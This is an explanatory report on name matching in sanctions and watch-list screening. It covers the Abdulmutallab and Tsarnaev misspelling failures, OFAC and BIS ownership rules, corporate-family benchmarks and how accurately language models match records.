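On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to detonate a bomb on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit. In November his father had visited the US embassy in Abuja, worried that his son had fallen under the influence of extremists. The next day the embassy cabled Washington that Abdulmutallab might be involved with extremists based in Yemen, according to State Department evidence to the US Senate.

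Officials misspelled his name in the cable and in their visa search. The search missed his valid US visa, so the cable did not mention it. The embassy also entered him in the State Department's lookout database, with his name spelled correctly. The department later said that the system shared this entry automatically. The embassy had therefore used both spellings, and comparing the cable with the lookout entry would have exposed the mistake.

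Official inquiries disagreed about how much the misspelling of Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab's name mattered. A preliminary White House review (2010) confirmed that it initially led the State Department to believe he had no valid visa, but concluded that officials would have revoked the visa only if intelligence agencies had first connected their reports and put him on a watch list. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) held that the department could have revoked it with the information it already had. The committee also thought that a "fuzzy logic" search, which tolerates small differences in spelling, or a search by passport number would probably have found the visa.

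The disagreement is about what officials would have done with a match. The White House review didn't dispute that a better search could have found one. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence identified fourteen failures, most of them concerning intelligence that agencies had not connected or shared. Besides the visa search, another name search also failed. A CIA counterterrorism office looked for other information on Abdulmutallab, but its search was too limited to find the key reports.

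Some of the intelligence only partly identified him, and agencies did not nominate people for the government's database of terrorist identities on such evidence. The committee recommended accepting partial identities. Analysts could then add details to an entry as they learned them, but until they did, an entry with only part of a name would also match many more innocent people.

The State Department's inspector general later reported improvements to the visa system, including a new online application. It also recommended checking whether the people named in earlier cables of this kind had had their visas revoked or their names entered in the lookout database. Rechecking old cases is useful whenever an operator finds a fault in a name search, because the same fault may have caused the search to miss other people.

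### Two border alerts for one traveller

In the Tsarnaev case, the FBI initially identified the right person. In March 2011 Russia's security service sent it a memorandum about Tsarnaev that gave two wrong birth dates, 21 October 1987 and 21 October 1988, instead of 21 October 1986. The FBI's English translation spelled his surname Tsarnayev. According to the Inspectors General, the agent in charge worked out the correct spelling and birth date, and a customs officer entered both in an alert in the border database. The FBI closed its assessment in June, having found no link to terrorism.

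In September the Russians sent substantially the same information to the CIA, which passed it on for the terrorist watch list. The watch list used the Tsarnayev spelling, one further variant of the surname and the two wrong birth years. The border database received four records from it, one for each combination of spelling and birth year. Listing combinations is a reasonable way to cover uncertainty, but it works only if one of them is right, and all four records had the wrong birth year.

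Tsarnaev flew to Russia in January 2012 and returned on 17 July. At the airport in New York, an officer scanned his valid residence card, took his photograph and fingerprints, confirmed his identity and admitted him. Nobody sent him for a second, more thorough inspection. The check correctly established that the card was his but did not connect him to the watch list.

The inquiries explain this differently. The Inspectors General attribute it to customs procedures and to the display status of the first alert, which had not appeared on border officers' screens since March 2012. That alert had the correct name and called for a second inspection. *The Road to Boston* (2014), a report by the House Homeland Security Committee's majority staff, attributes it to the differences between the two alerts and the inaccurate watch-list record. The watch-list alert, which had the wrong surname and birth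 year, included an instruction to detain him even if officers were unsure of an exact match.

Both explanations can be true, because the accurate alert was hidden from the officer and the second was inaccurate. A match with the second alert would have made up for the hidden one. Neither report establishes that a second inspection would have prevented the bombing.

The spelling alone should have been easy to handle, since the two surnames are one edit apart and share a Soundex key. The wrong birth year made the match much harder. With the field weights used earlier for the Zaytsev pair, agreement on given name, surname and birth date adds up to 29.5 bits. Under exact comparison, only the given name agrees, and the total is −1.1 bits. Treating Tsarnayev as the same surname raises the total to 12.0 bits, but if one random pair in a million is a match, the odds that this pair is a match are still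 only about 1 in 240.

The remaining obstacle is the exact comparison of birth dates. One of the two wrong dates had the right day and month but was a year off. Under the screening policy in Huyut's test, this kind of difference is a minor discrepancy, and a reviewer may not dismiss an alert because of it. A scoring model could likewise give partial credit for a matching day and month.

On 9 May 2013, less than a month after the Boston Marathon bombing, US Customs and Border Protection finished adding a feature to its name-recognition software to standardise Russian names, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The feature addresses the surname but does not correct the wrong birth year.

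The record could also have been corrected without better software. In December 2011, seven months before Tsarnaev's return, an analyst on an FBI-led task force noticed that the watch-list entry concerned the man the FBI had already assessed in Boston, but nobody used this match to correct the entry. The House committee found that the watch list's managers did not ask the FBI for its corrections and that the FBI did not volunteer them. It recommended requiring agencies to pass on such corrections. Sharing the whole file might have been counterproductive, however, as the Inspectors General thought that news of the closed assessment could have led to Tsarnaev's removal from the watch list.

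## Company ownership and corporate families

Software that connected Tsarnaev with Tsarnayev would have been right, because both were spellings of one man's name. An ownership check, however, has to connect different parties. HEICO Corp owns Blue Aerospace LLC, but they are separately registered companies, so a matcher that declared them the same party would make a false match. A rule about HEICO and everything it owns still applies to both.

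The link between a subsidiary and its owner may not appear in either company's record. The name "Blue Aerospace" doesn't indicate that HEICO owns the company, and a customer file can have the correct address and bank account without mentioning HEICO. The link is recorded in a corporate filing, so an operator can't find it by lowering a match threshold or adding alternative spellings.

The operator has to work out which registered company the customer is, then find out who owns it, and then check each owner against the list. The first and last steps are entity resolution, but the second is research. A database should store the ownership as a link between two records, with the percentage owned and the dates. If HEICO sold Blue Aerospace, the operator could then end the link instead of having to separate merged records account by account.

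### How the 50 Percent Rule counts shares

When OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, blocks a person or company, Americans must freeze that party's property and may not deal in it. OFAC can't list every company a blocked party owns, so its 50 Percent Rule covers the unlisted ones. According to a summary in the Federal Register (2025), the rule generally applies to any entity that blocked persons own "50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate".

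Under OFAC's published guidance, blocked persons "indirectly" own shares held through another entity only if they own at least 50% of that entity. In the guidance's first example, blocked person X owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B. X's economic interest in B is only 25%, but OFAC treats A as blocked and counts its whole 50% stake, so B is blocked too. If the chain continued in the same way for five companies, the last one would still be blocked, although X's economic interest in it would be about 3%.

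A program can apply the rule as follows:

1. Start with a set containing every blocked party on the list.
2. For each company outside the set, add up the shares that members of the set hold in it directly.
3. Add every company with a total of 50% or more to the set.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no new company qualifies.

Four small cases show how the result can differ from multiplication. X and Y are blocked persons, and each case stands alone.

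| Holdings | Blocked persons' share by multiplication | Result under the 50 Percent Rule |
|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A; A owns 50% of B | 25% of B | B is blocked |
| X owns 50% of A and 50% of B; A and B each own 25% of C | 25% of C | C is blocked |
| X owns 30% of A; Y owns 20% of A | 50% of A | A is blocked |
| X owns 49% of A and 10% of B; A owns 90% of B | 54.1% of B | B is not blocked |

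In the last case A falls just short of 50%, so none of its shares in B count, and only X's direct 10% remains. Multiplication would therefore miss the companies at the end of the first two structures and raise a false alert in the fourth, which doesn't meet the ownership test. The choice of method also matters for private rules. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a customer, its stake in the customer is 36% by multiplication. But a cascade would bring the customer under Anthropic's rule on companies more than 50% owned "directly or indirectly".

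Adding up several owners' shares also makes the result depend on name matching. In the third case, if the share register spells Y's name differently from the sanctions list and the check misses the match, the total falls to 30% and A passes, as does any company that A half owns. An operator therefore can't limit its name checks to majority shareholders.

### The Affiliates Rule and the equal joint venture

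BIS, the US export-control agency, keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain US goods and technology. BIS used to apply these restrictions to a listed company's branches, but to its legally separate subsidiaries only if they were also listed. A listed company could set up a new subsidiary faster than BIS could list it.

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 addressed this by adopting OFAC's threshold. It applies to any foreign company if listed parties own "at least 50 percent" of it, counting indirect and combined holdings as OFAC does. In the rule's example, listed companies A and B own 35% and 15% of company C. Together they own 50%, so the restrictions apply to C. They also apply to company D because C owns half of it.

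In this example, A and B face different licensing terms, and the stricter terms apply to C whichever holds the larger stake. A missed match on a small shareholder can therefore lead an exporter to apply the wrong terms even when it correctly concludes that it needs a licence.

BIS made exporters strictly liable for finding out who owns the other parties to a transaction, so an honest mistake is no defence. It also acknowledged that the government's combined screening list would no longer be exhaustive, because it would leave out the affiliates. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but can't establish how much, it has to resolve the question, get a licence or find an exception that applies. This requirement sensibly prevents exporters from treating an unknown percentage as zero, but it doesn't help an exporter that has never heard of the listed owner.

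The Affiliates Rule is not currently in force. A later notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025, six weeks after it took effect. The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. The 2025 notice estimated that a year's suspension would spare exporters 245 licence applications. That small figure leaves out most of the work, which is checking the owners of customers who turn out not to need a licence.

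An equal joint venture meets a threshold of "at least 50%" but not one of "more than 50%". If a listed Chinese company and an unlisted American one each own half of a factory in Vietnam, the factory meets the BIS and OFAC thresholds but not Anthropic's. If the Chinese company sold its partner a single share, the factory would fall below all three. WilmerHale's *Beware of Affiliates* (2025) explains that BIS issued a temporary licence alongside its ownership rule. The licence covered some transactions with joint ventures, including those with an unlisted partner headquartered in the United States.

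Equal joint ventures can also cause errors in databases that assign each company to only one corporate family, a set of legally separate companies under common ownership. If two companies each own half of a factory business but its record has room for only one parent, the result of the check depends on which parent a clerk entered.

An investor with 40% of the shares and the right to appoint most of the board can control a company without meeting any 50% ownership test. BIS treats a significant minority stake or overlapping board membership as a warning sign that requires further investigation, and it can still list such a company by name. The November 2026 rule on remote computing depends instead on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

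OFAC's 50 Percent Rule is based on ownership, but the agency has also acted on the basis of control. The law firm Davis Polk describes several enforcement actions between 2022 and 2025 involving a US trust that OFAC considered blocked because a blocked person could direct it, although he did not own 50% of it. Davis Polk sees these actions as in tension with the rule. An operator can program the percentage test but needs a person to judge who directs a trust.

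### What matching software finds in corporate families

Ordinary matching software can find some family links, because many subsidiaries carry the parent's name. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, measured how well this works. His public benchmark, CORPFAM, uses US federal contract award records for the 2025 fiscal year, which have 6,638,350 rows and cover 104,459 suppliers. The records give each supplier's identifier and, separately, the identifier and name of its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its family. Suppliers state their own parents when they register, and a false statement has legal consequences.

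Of the suppliers in those records that reported an ultimate parent, 86.3% named themselves. This is the correct entry for a company with no parent, but treating every entry as a family link would fill the test with companies paired with themselves, which any string comparison would match correctly. Removing these pairs left 14,288 links, and Gupta later excluded 572 more, mainly because some large "families" looked like registration errors.

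The finished benchmark has 54,864 pairs in 10,307 families. A quarter of the pairs are true links between a subsidiary and its ultimate parent, and the rest match a subsidiary with another family's parent. Gupta sorted the pairs into three groups by comparing the two names. In an identical pair, the names are the same apart from details such as capital letters and punctuation. In a visible pair, the names differ but share at least one distinctive word (words such as "Inc" and "Holdings" do not count). In an invisible pair, the names share no distinctive word.

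| Type of pair | True links | Found by best string method | Found by embedding model | Proposed by any of seven blocking schemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 7,541 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Visible | 2,953 | 49.9% | 64.3% | 91.0% |
| Invisible | 3,222 | 4.2% | 4.7% | 6.8% |

The best string method compares the three-letter sequences in two names and gives more weight to rare sequences. Gupta describes it in his abstract as the strongest of his five matchers, but the embedding model found more of the visible and invisible links, and its precision was only one percentage point lower (88.6% against 89.6%).

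The string method found 67.3% of all true links, but most of those links joined companies with the same name, so the overall figure hides the failure. When Gupta weighted each link by the value of the subsidiary's contracts, the figure fell to 60.1%.

He reports recall for each type of pair because F1, which combines precision and recall, depends on how common true links are. In the test set, 97.3% of identical pairs were true links, so a program that always answered "yes" would get an F1 score of almost 99 out of 100 on them. The same program would score 18.5 on visible pairs.

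Those matcher results don't include the links lost in blocking. Gupta measured these losses on a roster of 114,230 companies, which has about 6.5 billion possible pairs. Two of his seven blocking schemes look for shared distinctive words, so by definition they find no invisible links. The other five use short letter sequences, alphabetical neighbours, Soundex codes, addresses and embeddings, and each found less than 3% of the invisible links. All seven together found 6.8%, so the other 93.2% would never reach a matcher.

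Using all seven schemes also requires many more comparisons. Searching by shared words alone produced 1.5 million candidate pairs, which included 68.7% of all true links. All seven schemes together produced 13.1 million pairs, which included 76.2%, so each extra true link required roughly 11,000 extra comparisons.

Addresses rarely help to link a parent and subsidiary with unrelated names. Only 5.9% of the parents ever received a contract themselves, and the contract data have no address or phone number for the rest, many of which are holding companies that exist only to own other companies. Where both companies in an invisible true link had an address, the addresses matched in only 10% of cases. A model trained on addresses and phone numbers did no better on invisible pairs than answering "yes" to all of them.

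In an earlier version of this test, the model appeared to succeed, with an F1 of 88 on invisible pairs. Gupta had built each false pair from two subsidiaries and each true pair from a subsidiary and its parent. Parents usually lacked an address, so the model could tell true pairs from false ones by the missing address, without learning anything about ownership. A buyer testing a commercial ownership tool could make the same mistake, and can avoid it by building the false pairs from subsidiaries and the wrong parents.

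### Are the invisible links real?

A link between two companies with unrelated names could be a registration error, and some of the families were plainly wrong. In one, a removals company appeared as the parent of 103 waste-management businesses. Gupta first tried to filter out such cases with a rule based on dissimilar names, but it also flagged genuine conglomerates, including Berkshire Hathaway. He then inspected 28 large families by hand and excluded eight. Most of the links this removed were invisible ones, which could have affected the result, so he repeated the test without any exclusions. The best matcher then found an even smaller share of the invisible links, 0.9%.

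Gupta looked for independent evidence in Exhibit 21, a list of subsidiaries that companies file with their annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Lawyers prepare it under securities law, separately from any registration for government contracts. Gupta checked 1,575 links against 160 of these filings and confirmed 77.7%. Among the invisible links, he confirmed 510 of 794, or 64.2%, including the link between Aerojet Rocketdyne and its parent, L3Harris Technologies.

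Long lists of company names will produce some matches by chance, so he also compared subsidiaries with the wrong documents. The confirmation rate fell to 0.16% with a random other parent's list, and to 0.41% with a different document from the right parent, such as a contract. In the hardest comparison, which used the wrong parent's list of about the same length, the rate was 5.8%. Even at that rate, chance explains little of the 64.2%.

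The remaining 35.8% are not necessarily errors, because companies may leave minor subsidiaries out of Exhibit 21 and Gupta's software could not read every filing completely. Even if all of them were errors and the string method had found none of them, its recall on the real links would rise only from 4.2% to about 6.5%, so faulty data can't explain the result. However, the confirmed sample over-represents large families whose parents file reports in the United States, and Gupta did not audit the small families.

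The government's own records are also inconsistent. The same registrations are available through an online lookup service and in the bulk contract data. For 248 suppliers, both sources listed a parent other than the supplier itself. The parent identifiers matched in 64.9% of these cases and the parent names in 73.8%. In 18.5%, the two parents' names had no distinctive word in common. Another 264 suppliers had a parent in one source and none in the other.

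Gupta found that the sources disagreed because companies had changed hands, registrations had lagged behind takeovers, and some entries were wrong. He concludes that a method that agrees with these data much more than 73.8% of the time is probably learning their errors. That limit is approximate because the sample was small. Where a company was sold between two snapshots, both sources may have been right at the time. An operator could reduce these disagreements by storing the date on which each ownership fact was true.

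### From pairs to whole families

An operator that wants to bar a corporate family needs the complete list of its members. Gupta tested how well software could reconstruct families with at least two subsidiaries, using the string comparison to link records and transitive closure to group them. With ordinary blocking, the software reconstructed 16.6% of the test families exactly. When it compared every pair instead, F1 for individual pairs rose from 32.2 to 39.4, but the share of families reconstructed exactly fell to 14.9%.

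The extra comparisons added false links as well as true ones, and transitive closure then merged unrelated families through the false links. The test had only 181 families, and the fall from 30 to 27 could easily be chance, so the low level is firmer evidence than the change.

CORPFAM can't test a 50 Percent calculation because it records only the company at the top of each family, without ownership percentages or the companies in between. It also covers a single year of US contracting, and its suppliers had declared their parents openly. Companies that want to hide an owner will be harder to link to that owner. Gupta did not test whether a language model has already learned some of these relationships from its training text.

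### Looking up the owners

Gupta proposes to fix this by consulting ownership filings before choosing which records to compare. An operator can start from the customer, look up its owners, then their owners, and check every name up to the top. Or it can start from the deny list and add the companies that each listed party owns in advance. The second approach makes checking customers faster, because most of the ownership problem becomes ordinary name matching. But the operator has to keep the longer list up to date, and it will be missing any company too small or too new to appear in the listed party's filings.

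The Exhibit 21 check gives some idea of the possible gain. Reading the parent's own filing confirmed 64.2% of the invisible links that Gupta checked, while all the blocking schemes together proposed only 6.8% of invisible links. The figures aren't directly comparable, because he checked only parents he could find in the securities records and already knew which parent's filing to open, whereas a search that starts with the subsidiary has to find the right filing first.

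Each additional link in a chain of owners also makes a check more likely to miss a listed owner. Suppose an operator identifies the correct registered company for 95% of its customers, its sources contain 80% of ownership links, and it recognises a listed owner's name 90% of the time. If the listed owner is two links above the customer and the errors are independent, the check finds the owner in about 55% of cases (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.90).

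The most obvious international source is the register of Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs), 20-character codes for organisations that take part in financial transactions. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) runs the system. According to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026), there were more than 3.1 million active identifiers at the end of June, and 99% of all registrants had reported information about their parents. The 99% includes registrants that reported having no parent.

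| What registrants report about their direct parent | Share | What a check learns |
|---|---|---|
| A parent that has an LEI | 4% | Which company the parent is |
| A parent that has no LEI | 4% | That a parent exists |
| No parent under the register's definition | 89% | That no company consolidates its accounts |
| Information that is not public | 3% | Nothing about the owner |

Many of the 89% may be independent companies, so the figure doesn't mean that 89% of owners are missing. But the register defines a parent as a company that includes the registrant in its consolidated accounts, not one that owns half the shares. Often neither partner in an equal joint venture consolidates it as a subsidiary, so the venture can truthfully report no parent even though one partner's half share meets OFAC's threshold. A company owned entirely by one person also has no parent company to report, even if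 that person is under sanctions.

The register seldom contains the percentages that an ownership calculation needs. Peixoto (2026) built the research dataset *gleif_ownership* from the register's files of 1 October 2026 and counted 170,510 links between companies and their direct or ultimate parents. Only 20,579 links, or 12%, included an ownership percentage, and a few of those percentages were above 100%. Four companies appeared as their own parents.

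Public sources fully supported about half the links to direct parents (51.2%), while 42.6% rested entirely on information from the company itself. Companies should renew their records every year, but only 62% of identifiers were in good standing in June. A lapsed record may still be correct, but nobody has confirmed it recently. The non-renewal rate was 97.8% in China and 71.4% in Russia, two countries that matter a great deal for the ownership rules described here.

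GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) gave the register an average quality score of 99.99 in May, but such a score is a poor guide to missing owners. The report also promotes using AI to extract ownership relationships from company reports into structured records, which could fill gaps where a company report names the owner. These records would need checking, because if a program attached a subsidiary to the wrong parent, the mistake would reach everyone who used the register.

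When some owners are unknown, an operator can calculate a range for the blocked share. Suppose a register shows that a blocked person owns 30% of a customer and cleared shareholders own 45%, but lists no owner for the remaining 25%. The blocked share is between 30% and 55%, so the operator can't clear the customer. If cleared shareholders owned 55%, the blocked share could be at most 45%, and the customer would pass the ownership test whoever held the rest. A program that counted only known holdings would report 30% in both cases and clear both customers.

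The range is reliable only if the named shareholders are the real owners. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes blocked people who gave up property on paper but kept their interest in it, often through relatives, trusts or people who lent their names. Vladimir Potanin, a Russian billionaire whom the United States sanctioned in December 2022, transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each benefiting one of his children. A calculation based on the registered owners would have put his share at zero. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and stopped their money moving through US banks. It added the company and the foundations to its sanctions list in June 2024.

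OFAC suggests several warning signs, including a sale on unreasonable terms, a transfer to a relative, a transfer close to the date of the sanctions, and evasive answers about the former owner's role. It doesn't treat any of them as decisive. An operator can check for some of them automatically only if its database keeps former owners and transfer dates. If each update overwrites the previous owner, a transfer from a sanctioned man to his nephew leaves only the nephew's name on record.

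Some ownership failures occur even when a firm has the relevant information. In June 2025 OFAC imposed a penalty of almost $216 million on GVA Capital, a San Francisco investment firm that had managed money for a sanctioned Russian oligarch through his nephew. According to OFAC, the firm knew that the nephew was acting for the oligarch, so it already knew more than any register would have shown.

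## Using a language model to decide whether two records match

An ownership filing may name a shareholder as Evgenii Zaitsev when the deny list has a Yevgeniy Zaytsev, and somebody has to decide whether they are the same person. Language models have learned from text in which Russian names appear in many spellings, so they may match the two names without a rule for each transliteration standard. They can also use details that a string similarity measure ignores, such as a job title.

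A program writes both records as text, adds an instruction and asks the model whether they refer to the same party. It then turns the reply into a declared match or non-match. Peeters, Steiner and Bizer (2023), in *Entity Matching using Large Language Models*, tried ten wordings of the question on six models and found that no wording was best for all of them. On one set of product offers, GPT-4o's F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 87% when the prompt told it to answer yes or no, and 24% when the same prompt omitted that instruction.

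Part of that gap may come from the program that read the replies. It counted any reply without the word "yes" as a non-match, so "They are the same product" would have counted as a non-match. In a deny-list check, this rule would turn every unclear reply into a missed match. Sending unclear replies to a reviewer would be safer.

### Asking for similarities or for contradictions

A language model can be prompted to look for evidence that two records match, or for evidence that they don't. The choice matters most when the records contain little information. If they share a name and city and contain nothing else, a model looking for similarities may find too few and classify the records as different, which risks a missed match. If it is prompted to look for contradictions instead, it finds none and classifies them as the same, which risks a false match.

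Small models tend to reject a pair when they have little evidence. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient RAG for Entity Matching with LLMs*, report recall of only 50% and 48% on two of their nine datasets, although precision was above 93% on both. In one example, the model rejected two records of the same restaurant even though their addresses and phone numbers were equivalent. One record listed it as an Asian restaurant in Los Angeles, and the other as a Chinese restaurant in Pasadena. When the researchers added facts from Wikidata, such as that Pasadena is in Los Angeles County, the best version of their system on each dataset raised recall to 72% and 58% with almost no change in precision.

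For their OpenSanctions Pairs benchmark, Smith and colleagues used a contradiction prompt, in which they told the model that spelling variations and missing fields are normal and that it should answer "same" unless it finds an explicit conflict. A model that follows this prompt should match the Zaytsev records, which conflict only in spelling, but not the records of the two Khalid Mehmoods, whose identity numbers conflict.

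With this prompt, a model can mistake a typing error for a contradiction. Smith and colleagues found that models rejected some true matches because a date or an identifier was off by one. The wrong birth year in Tamerlan Tsarnaev's watch-list entry was an error of this kind.

Their results include no run with a similarity prompt, so they don't show how much the contradiction prompt helped. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a related change on company records by telling models to check for evidence of a different company before answering. This helped one model tell companies apart, but two others made more false matches with it. Operators therefore have to test a prompt on the model they will use.

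### The OpenSanctions Pairs results

The benchmark's 755,540 pairs come from 293 sources and cover about a million records. Software matched 33.6% of the pairs automatically. Analysts compared the others side by side and looked for outside information when a case was ambiguous. They prioritised avoiding false matches over finding every true one. In all, 76.9% of the pairs are labelled as matches.

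To limit the cost, Smith and colleagues drew random samples of 10,000 or 1,000 pairs with the same share of matches as the full benchmark. The results below are for models given the contradiction prompt without worked examples or automatic tuning. The last two columns show errors per 1,000 true matches, calculated from precision and recall.

| Matcher | F1 | Precision | Recall | Missed matches | False matches |
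|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.1% | 9 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 13 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 97.8% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 7 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 80 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 92.7% | 86.8% | 99.4% | 6 | 152 |
| OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher | 91.3% | 84.5% | 99.4% | 6 | 183 |

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so a missed match lowers it as much as a false match. GPT-4o had the highest F1 because it made few errors of either kind. The rule-based matcher had the lowest F1 but missed fewer true matches than GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.5 scored four F1 points higher than the rule-based matcher but missed about 14 times as many true matches.

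Whether GPT-4o or the rule-based matcher is the better choice depends on the cost of each type of error. For every 1,000 true matches, GPT-4o makes about 171 fewer false matches than the rule-based matcher and misses about 3 more true ones. The rule-based matcher is preferable only if one missed match costs more than about 55 false ones. A bank that compares the cost of a reviewer's time with a fine like Halifax's £160,000 might well decide that a missed match costs that much. Claude Opus 4.5's stricter matching would make it a poor choice for a deny list but could suit an allow list.

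Tuning a prompt can raise F1 and still increase the number of missed matches. Smith and colleagues used a program that rewrites prompts and tests the results. For Llama-3.1-8B, F1 rose from 94.1% to 95.9%, but recall fell from 98.7% to 94.0%, which more than quadrupled the false-negative rate. Rewriting the prompt for the DeepSeek model also raised F1 slightly but tripled the false-negative rate, from 0.7% to 2.1%. The new prompt kept the request for contradictions but no longer made "same" the explicit default, which may explain the extra missed matches.

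Among the three Claude models in the test, the newer ones missed more matches. Recall fell from 99.4% for Claude 3 Haiku to 96.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 92.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, while precision rose from 86.8% to 99.1%.

### From benchmark pairs to a screening system

These figures don't describe a whole check, as the earlier example of a company with 50 listed customers shows. Its screen raised 2,000 alerts, which included 40 of the 50. If GPT-4o reviewed the alerts with the same error rates as in the benchmark, it would confirm almost all of the 40 and wrongly confirm about 80 of the other 1,960. Staff would then have about 120 alerts to read instead of 2,000.

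Using the model to review alerts would save a lot of work, but precision would be about 33% rather than 98.8%, because most alerts are false while most benchmark pairs are true matches. Ten listed customers triggered no alert, so their records would never reach the model. Counting them, recall for the whole check would be about 79% with GPT-4o and 74% with Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark's recall also leaves out any matches lost in blocking.

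The automatic matches make the figures look better too. Smith and colleagues argue that this affects all matchers equally and doesn't change their ranking. But an operator also needs to know how many matches a model misses when the evidence is unclear. If Claude Opus 4.5 got all the automatic matches right, it missed about 14% of the matches that analysts had to judge, compared with 8% of all matches.

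Sample sizes also limit the comparison. The rule-based matcher was tested on 8,000 pairs and GPT-5.2 Pro on 800, where it missed about eight true matches. With so few misses, its false-negative rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.5%, so the test doesn't establish that it misses more than GPT-4o. Some apparent errors may also be the analysts' mistakes. Because most of the source lists are public, the models' training data may include some of the records.

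### Why names in another script fail

In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) changed only the script used to write names, to isolate its effect on matching. They took 601 people from Wikidata with two recorded names each, such as a birth name and a pseudonym. They showed models both names in Latin letters, then both in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi, and asked whether the names belonged to the same person. For comparison, they paired each person with someone else, nearly always of the same occupation.

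When asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recognised 35.1% of the same-person pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari. It rejected more than 99% of the different-person pairs in both scripts. Some low scores are understandable because a pseudonym need not resemble a birth name, but the gap between scripts remained among 154 pairs whose names were more than 80% similar in Latin letters. The model recognised 32.1% of these pairs in Latin letters and 10.8% in Devanagari.

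A matcher can miss true matches for two reasons. It may discriminate poorly, giving true matches and non-matches similar scores, or it may score them differently but have its threshold in the wrong place. Suppose three true matches score −1, −2 and −3, three non-matches score −6, −7 and −8, and the model answers "same" only above 0. It misses every match, even though it ranks them all above the non-matches. Adding 4 to every score would correct all three misses without creating a false match.

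Gopal and colleagues measured discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true match scores higher than a randomly chosen non-match. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Qwen discriminated less well in Devanagari than in Latin letters, with an AUROC 0.037 lower. But its AUROC in Devanagari was still 0.952 on the 120 people held back for the final test, so the scores contained much more information than the answers did.

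They then added one constant to all of the model's scores, after choosing its value on a separate group of 120 people. The results for the held-out people in Devanagari were as follows:

| | Original threshold | With the added constant |
|---|---|---|
| True matches accepted | 5.8% | 80.8% |
| Non-matches accepted | 0.8% | 5.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.525 | 0.879 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true matches and the share of non-matches that the model classifies correctly. Most of the failure came from a badly placed threshold. Correcting the threshold also caused a roughly sixfold rise in the share of non-matches that the model accepted.

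The test was also easier than it looks, because the people in the non-matching pairs usually had quite different names. A simple program that compared only the spelling of the two names reached a balanced accuracy of 0.933, better than the repaired model. When Gopal and colleagues chose people with more similar names, the program's balanced accuracy fell to 0.796. The constant shows that Qwen's threshold was wrong for these names, but not that the repaired model could replace ordinary name matching.

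The same problem appeared in Malayalam, which has a different script and belongs to a different language family. Qwen recognised only 5.3% of same-person pairs among 374 people, although its AUROC was 0.925. Other models accepted too many pairs instead. Gemma-2-2b accepted 92% of the same-person pairs in Devanagari but also 75% of the different-person pairs. An operator who measured only recall would choose Gemma. A constant correction that fixed Qwen would make Gemma worse.

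To make this repair, an operator needs labelled pairs in each script and access to the model's internal scores. Some commercial models return only text, so the operator has no score to adjust.

### A threshold that moves with the number of records

Han and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the newest commercial models in any of these matching tests. They used French procurement records and took the right answers from company registration numbers, which the models couldn't see. The models saw one or more records of a company, each with a name, city and postcode, and decided whether a new record belonged to the same company. Branches counted as the same company. The test with the Claude models covered 100 companies, each with two non-matching records from companies with similar names.

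| Records shown | Sonnet 5: recall | Sonnet 5: non-matches accepted | Haiku 5.5: recall | Haiku 5.5: non-matches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 71% | 24.5% | 53% | 22% |

With one record, both models rejected almost everything. With sixteen records, they found many more true matches but also accepted about a quarter of the similarly named companies. Six open models followed the same pattern. Their AUROC rose by only 0.05 to 0.08, so most of the change in those models came from a lower threshold for accepting a match rather than better discrimination. Han and colleagues could not calculate AUROC for the Claude models because they returned no probabilities.

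In a deny-list check, a company with a single entry would be easier to miss than one with sixteen, even if the same model checked both. The test used deliberately difficult pairs, and the Claude models ran without extended reasoning. When Sonnet 5 used its default reasoning, the share of non-matches it accepted still rose from 4.5% to 25.0%. The six open models showed no such rise on Czech and Bulgarian records, where a single record with a full address usually identified the company. Adding street addresses to the French records did not remove the effect.

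One false match can also make another more likely. Han and colleagues replaced one of four correct records with a record from another company, then offered the model a second record from that company. Sonnet 5, with reasoning, accepted it in 24.5% of cases, compared with 13.2% when all four records were correct. The same could happen after a wrong merge in an AI agent's customer file.

### The Federal Reserve staff assessment

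*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) compares language models with the string measures that banks commonly use. Allen and Hatfield work at the US Federal Reserve, but the paper presents their own views. They tested eight models from four families, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, on 2,756 pairs of organisation names or street addresses based on US sanctions lists. Each model scored every pair from 0 to 100.

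A quarter of the pairs were identical and a quarter were clearly different. For the rest, GPT-4o invented small variations. "Havin Bank Ltd", for example, was a true match for "Havin Bank Limited", but "Haven Banking Co." was not. Compared with the best string method, the four larger models made 92% fewer false matches and found 11% more true ones. The smaller models found as many true matches and made 80% fewer false ones.

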